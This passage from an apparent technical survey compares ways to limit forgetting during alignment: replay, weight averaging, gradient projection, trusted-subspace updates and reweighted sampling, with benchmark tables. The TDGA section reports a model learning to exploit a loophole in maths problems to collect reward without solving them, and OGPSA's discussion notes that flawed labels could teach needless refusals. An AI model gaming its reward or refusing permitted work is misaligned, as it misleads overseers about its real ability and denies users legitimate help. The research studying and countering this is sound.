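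Replay roughly doubled the training time, but the largest PPO-ptx run still used under 2% of the computation that had gone into pre-training GPT-3. A larger γ lowered the reward model's scores, but labellers' ratings hardly changed. The clearest drawback was a loss of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the share of true and informative answers fell from 75.2% with PPO to 68.9% with PPO-ptx for the largest model, and from 52.4% to 28.5% for the smallest. Pre-training text contains many of these misconceptions, so training on it again may have brought some of them back.

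Replay also requires the pre-training data, which most developers of open models don't publish.

### Averaging the weights before and after alignment

Weight averaging needs no old data. If θ₀ stands for the model's weights before alignment and θ₁ for its weights afterwards, the merged model has the weights

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁.

At α = 0 this is the old model, and at α = 1 it is the aligned one. Averaging can work here because the aligned model began as a copy of the old one, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. Without any further training, a developer can build models at several values of α, measure each one's reward and its scores on other tasks, and plot reward against those scores to trace a curve between the old model and the aligned one.

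To see why a point on the curve might be better than either end, suppose that the alignment reward falls with the square of the distance from θ₁, and performance on old tasks falls with the square of the distance from θ₀. The merged model then keeps a share 1 − (1 − α)² of the alignment gain and suffers a share α² of the forgetting:

| α | Alignment gain kept | Forgetting suffered |
|---|---|---|
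| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Real models needn't follow these squares, but any curve of this general shape makes the first steps away from either end cheap.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how scores on other tasks changed as reward rose for OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model whose pre-training data is public. After instruction-tuning the model, they repeatedly sampled 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the highest-reward answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

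One study compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, a penalty on changes to the output probabilities, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small added matrices. Every method that reduced forgetting also reduced the reward, but weight averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

In a separate test with PPO, the researchers set the KL weight to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger KL weights reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging model weights preserved more of the old abilities for the same loss of reward. The comparison is a little unequal because each KL weight requires a new training run, while the whole averaging curve comes from one run. PPO was also unstable, and with KL weights below 0.05 it collapsed before reaching its best reward, so the researchers couldn't test weaker penalties properly.

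Lin and colleagues also tested replay, with up to four times as much pre-training text as alignment data. Replay was better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the replayed text covered too little of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pre-training. (They put the share at about 0.03%, but four times their 400 million alignment tokens would be 0.13%.) More replay might have worked better. InstructGPT's developers used eight pre-training examples per answer because, with four, the model often still got worse at predicting pre-training text.

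### Averaging some layers more than others

The best value of α may differ between layers. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, keeping the aligned weights in the other two. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores for at least some values of α.

Their explanation is that early layers compute features, such as representations of words, that both old and new tasks use. Two models may rely on different features for similar tasks. If each feature sometimes fails, a model that combines both sets is less likely to have all its features fail at once. They prove a version of this for a simple classifier, which suggests that the explanation may hold for language models but is far from proving it.

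Heterogeneous averaging gives each of three groups of layers its own α while keeping the mean α fixed. It chooses the three values that maximize the merged model's probability of producing about 2,000 high-reward answers written by the aligned model. This worked better than using the same α for every layer. Six or nine groups worked slightly worse than three, probably because the extra values let the method overfit the alignment data.

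The researchers then applied the method to two open chat models, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| After merging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| After merging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

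Every score rose, but the gains are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report no loss of alignment performance. By their formula, however, that merged model is 80% the old model, and it would be surprising if it kept the whole alignment gain. They may have used α as the old model's weight in some experiments. Testing a few values of α is safer than relying on the published number.

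### Conflicting results on merging

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer drawback to averaging in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct further safety training, first with SFT and then with DPO. Both models became much better at resisting harmful requests on StrongREJECT but worse at following instructions on IFEval. Averaging the trained Llama model's weights with the original's recovered 78% of the IFEval loss but kept only 62% of the StrongREJECT gain. For Qwen, the figures were 69% and 56%.

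Harmon and colleagues are even more sceptical, and conclude that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting. The disagreement may arise partly because they compare results question by question, while Lin, Sun and their colleagues compare average scores. Suppose alignment makes a model fail 10 questions it used to answer correctly, and merging restores six of them but makes it fail four others. The merged model answers two more questions correctly than the aligned model, so its average score is higher, but it still fails eight that the original got right.

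The two studies also used different tests and models. Harmon and colleagues mostly tested finished models on multiple-choice questions, while Lin and colleagues merged two neighbouring stages of the same short pipeline and included translation and reading comprehension, where the model has to write its answer. If two models' weights have moved further apart, every average of them may perform poorly. Merging takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but the results don't justify assuming it will work on a new model.

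WARP, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, averages weights during training. In each round, developers train several policies separately, each with a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own weights. They merge these policies and then move the merged model part of the way back towards the model that started the round. The next round starts from this model. Each round requires several training runs instead of one.

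### Projecting gradients away from old skills

Merging partly undoes an update after it has caused damage, while gradient projection alters each update before it is applied. If a loss has gradient g, a small step Δ changes the loss by about g · Δ, the dot product of the two, so a small step at right angles to g leaves the loss nearly unchanged.

Take a model with only two parameters. The gradient of the alignment loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss on some general ability is (−0.6, 0.8). An ordinary step of size 0.1 against the alignment gradient is (−0.1, 0). It lowers the alignment loss by 0.1 but raises the general loss by 0.06. Projection changes the step as follows:

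1. Take the dot product of the two gradients, which is −0.6.
2. Multiply the general gradient by this number, giving (0.36, −0.48). This is the part of the alignment gradient that affects the general ability.
3. Subtract it from the alignment gradient, leaving (0.64, 0.48).
4. Step against what is left, by (−0.064, −0.048).

The general loss now changes by 0.0384 − 0.0384 = 0, and the alignment loss still falls by 0.064. Preserving the general ability reduces this step's progress on alignment by 36%.

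Orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), a method by Sun and colleagues, removes two gradient directions from every safety update. It computes one on a small sample of helpful answers and the other on a small sample of data about truthfulness. It recomputes both every five steps during DPO or every 30 during SFT. About 200 examples per direction were enough.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after SFT and DPO. StrongREJECT and WildChat measure how safely the model handles harmful requests, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. The replay here used 10,000 general instruction examples rather than pre-training text:

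| Version | StrongREJECT | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Safety training alone | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| With merging | 83.3 | 36.0 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 1.0 |
| With replay | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 4.1 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |

Projection kept more of the safety gain than merging or replay did and recovered over half the loss on IFEval. For Qwen, it recovered almost all of that loss, and the model's StrongREJECT score was slightly higher than with safety training alone (97.1 against 95.5).

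The separate scores are much better evidence for the method than the paper's headline figure, an average gain of 33.0% for Llama with projection, compared with 19.7% for safety training alone. The 33.0% can be reproduced by taking each test's change as a percentage of its starting score and averaging the ten percentages. This gives SimpleQA a very large influence, because a rise from 1.9 to 3.3 counts as a gain of 73%. Without SimpleQA, the average gain is 28.6% with projection and 31.4% for safety training alone.

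Projection protects only the abilities that the reference data represent. In tests with DPO on Qwen, safety training lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.3 to 1.6. The score was 1.9 with only the helpfulness direction removed and 3.2 with only the truthfulness direction removed. The directions also go out of date as the model changes. When they were computed only once, the score was 1.5.

The guarantee also covers only small steps, and many small errors can add up over a run. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately, can turn a projected gradient into a step that is no longer at right angles to the protected directions. Projection removes the shared component whether or not it is harmful. If the general gradient in the two-parameter example were (0.6, 0.8), the ordinary step would lower both losses, and projection would remove that benefit.

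In one comparison, plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes and replay 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection processed about 11% more tokens than plain SFT, and replay processed more than six times as many.

### Keeping updates inside a trusted subspace

OGPSA does nothing about errors in the preference signal. If the safety labels rewarded needless refusals, the model could learn to make them in any direction that the reference data do not restrict. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use projection in the opposite way, keeping a few directions that they trust and discarding everything else.

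Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), has three steps:

1. Train the model briefly on clean supervised data and record how each weight matrix changes.
2. Break each change into separate directions with a singular value decomposition, a standard method that ranks them by size, and keep the largest K.
3. During reinforcement learning, project every gradient onto these K directions, giving the larger ones more weight.

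With two parameters, the two methods can produce the same step. Discarding the direction (−0.6, 0.8) leaves only (0.8, 0.6), so trusting (0.8, 0.6) from the start has the same effect. In a real model the methods differ greatly, because OGPSA removes two directions out of billions, while TDGA with K = 10 keeps only ten of the possibly thousands of directions in the output of each weight matrix.

Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with mathematics problems containing a deliberate loophole, which let the model earn reward without solving them. They measured true reward on versions without the loophole. All runs had a weak KL penalty, with β = 0.001:

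| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model learned the loophole within about 50 steps, and by the end of the second pass it could no longer solve the problems without the loophole. Gradient regularisation, which did well against a flawed judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, only delayed the collapse. With TDGA, true reward hardly fell, but the proxy reward started to climb after about 200 steps for K = 5 and K = 10, so a longer run might still have ended in reward hacking.

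The idea came from comparing one run that hacked the reward with one that didn't. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed fairly constant in the clean run, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the direction didn't change. In the hacking run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower. This fits the explanation that hacking pulls training in a new direction, but two runs aren't enough to establish it.

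The result is striking but preliminary, because the experiment covers only one model and one obvious loophole. It has no control run that projects onto the same number of random directions, so it is hard to tell whether the trusted directions matter or whether any restriction this tight would have slowed the hacking. Deng and colleagues also didn't test the model's other abilities. The main obstacle to using the method on preferences is getting clean data. A developer can check that a worked solution to a mathematics problem is right, but a set of preferred answers may contain the flattery or padding that the method is supposed to keep out.

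### Reweighting answers at inference

The last approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead samples several answers, scores them with a reward model, and uses the scores to choose one. Best-of-n is the simplest version. Turning selection off restores the model's original behaviour exactly, so no knowledge is permanently lost. While selection is on, users see only the chosen answers, and a faulty reward model can still favour bad ones.

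Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second control to this process. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. With one reference model and one reward model, the target distribution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^a × exp(b r(y)).

At a = 1, this is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/b. A larger a shifts probability from answers that are rare under the reference model to those that are common. To approximate the target, the system samples n answers from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to π_ref(y)^(a−1) × exp(b r(y)).

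In the earlier example with a harmless answer A, a good answer B and an overrated answer C, no KL penalty could raise the true reward above about 0.32. The second control can, but only within a narrow range:

| a | b | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 23% | 75% | 2% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.4% | 9% | 91% | −0.82 |

Raising b from 10 to 12 turns the best result into the worst. The table assumes unlimited sampling. Since the reference model produces C only 1% of the time, a set of 20 samples would lack C 82% of the time, and C then couldn't be chosen. A set of 200 would lack it only 13% of the time. More samples can therefore make the choice worse, as Gao and colleagues found with best-of-n.

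Because the right weights are hard to guess, Wang and colleagues fit them to 200 calibration questions with known correct answers. They first tried this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. The reference model was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% if it always gave its most likely answer, and the researchers built artificial reward models with chosen levels of accuracy. A system that followed only the reward model was exactly as accurate as that model. With calibrated weights, a poor reward model had little influence, and accuracy was about the same as the reference model's. When the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, calibration could make its weight, b, negative, because the answer it scored highest was then a useful sign of what to avoid.

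This works because the calibration questions show how often the reward model is wrong. As with estimates of a proxy's correlation with the true reward, a small sample can miss rare errors, and users might later ask different kinds of questions. Open-ended preferences also have no answer key, so developers would have to pay for trustworthy judgements of the calibration answers.

A second experiment combined four small language models to answer GSM8K questions. One model wrote up to 200 answers, and all four scored them by how probable they found them. These are the accuracies, averaged over different numbers of samples, with the best-of-n column showing whichever version did best:

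| Model writing the answers | One answer | Best-of-n | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The weaker models improved a lot, mostly because a stronger model selected from their answers. When Gemma generated the answers, calibration gave Phi's scores a weight of 33.9 and Gemma's almost none. Generating a single answer with Phi would have taken less compute than scoring dozens of Gemma's, and it would have been right more often.
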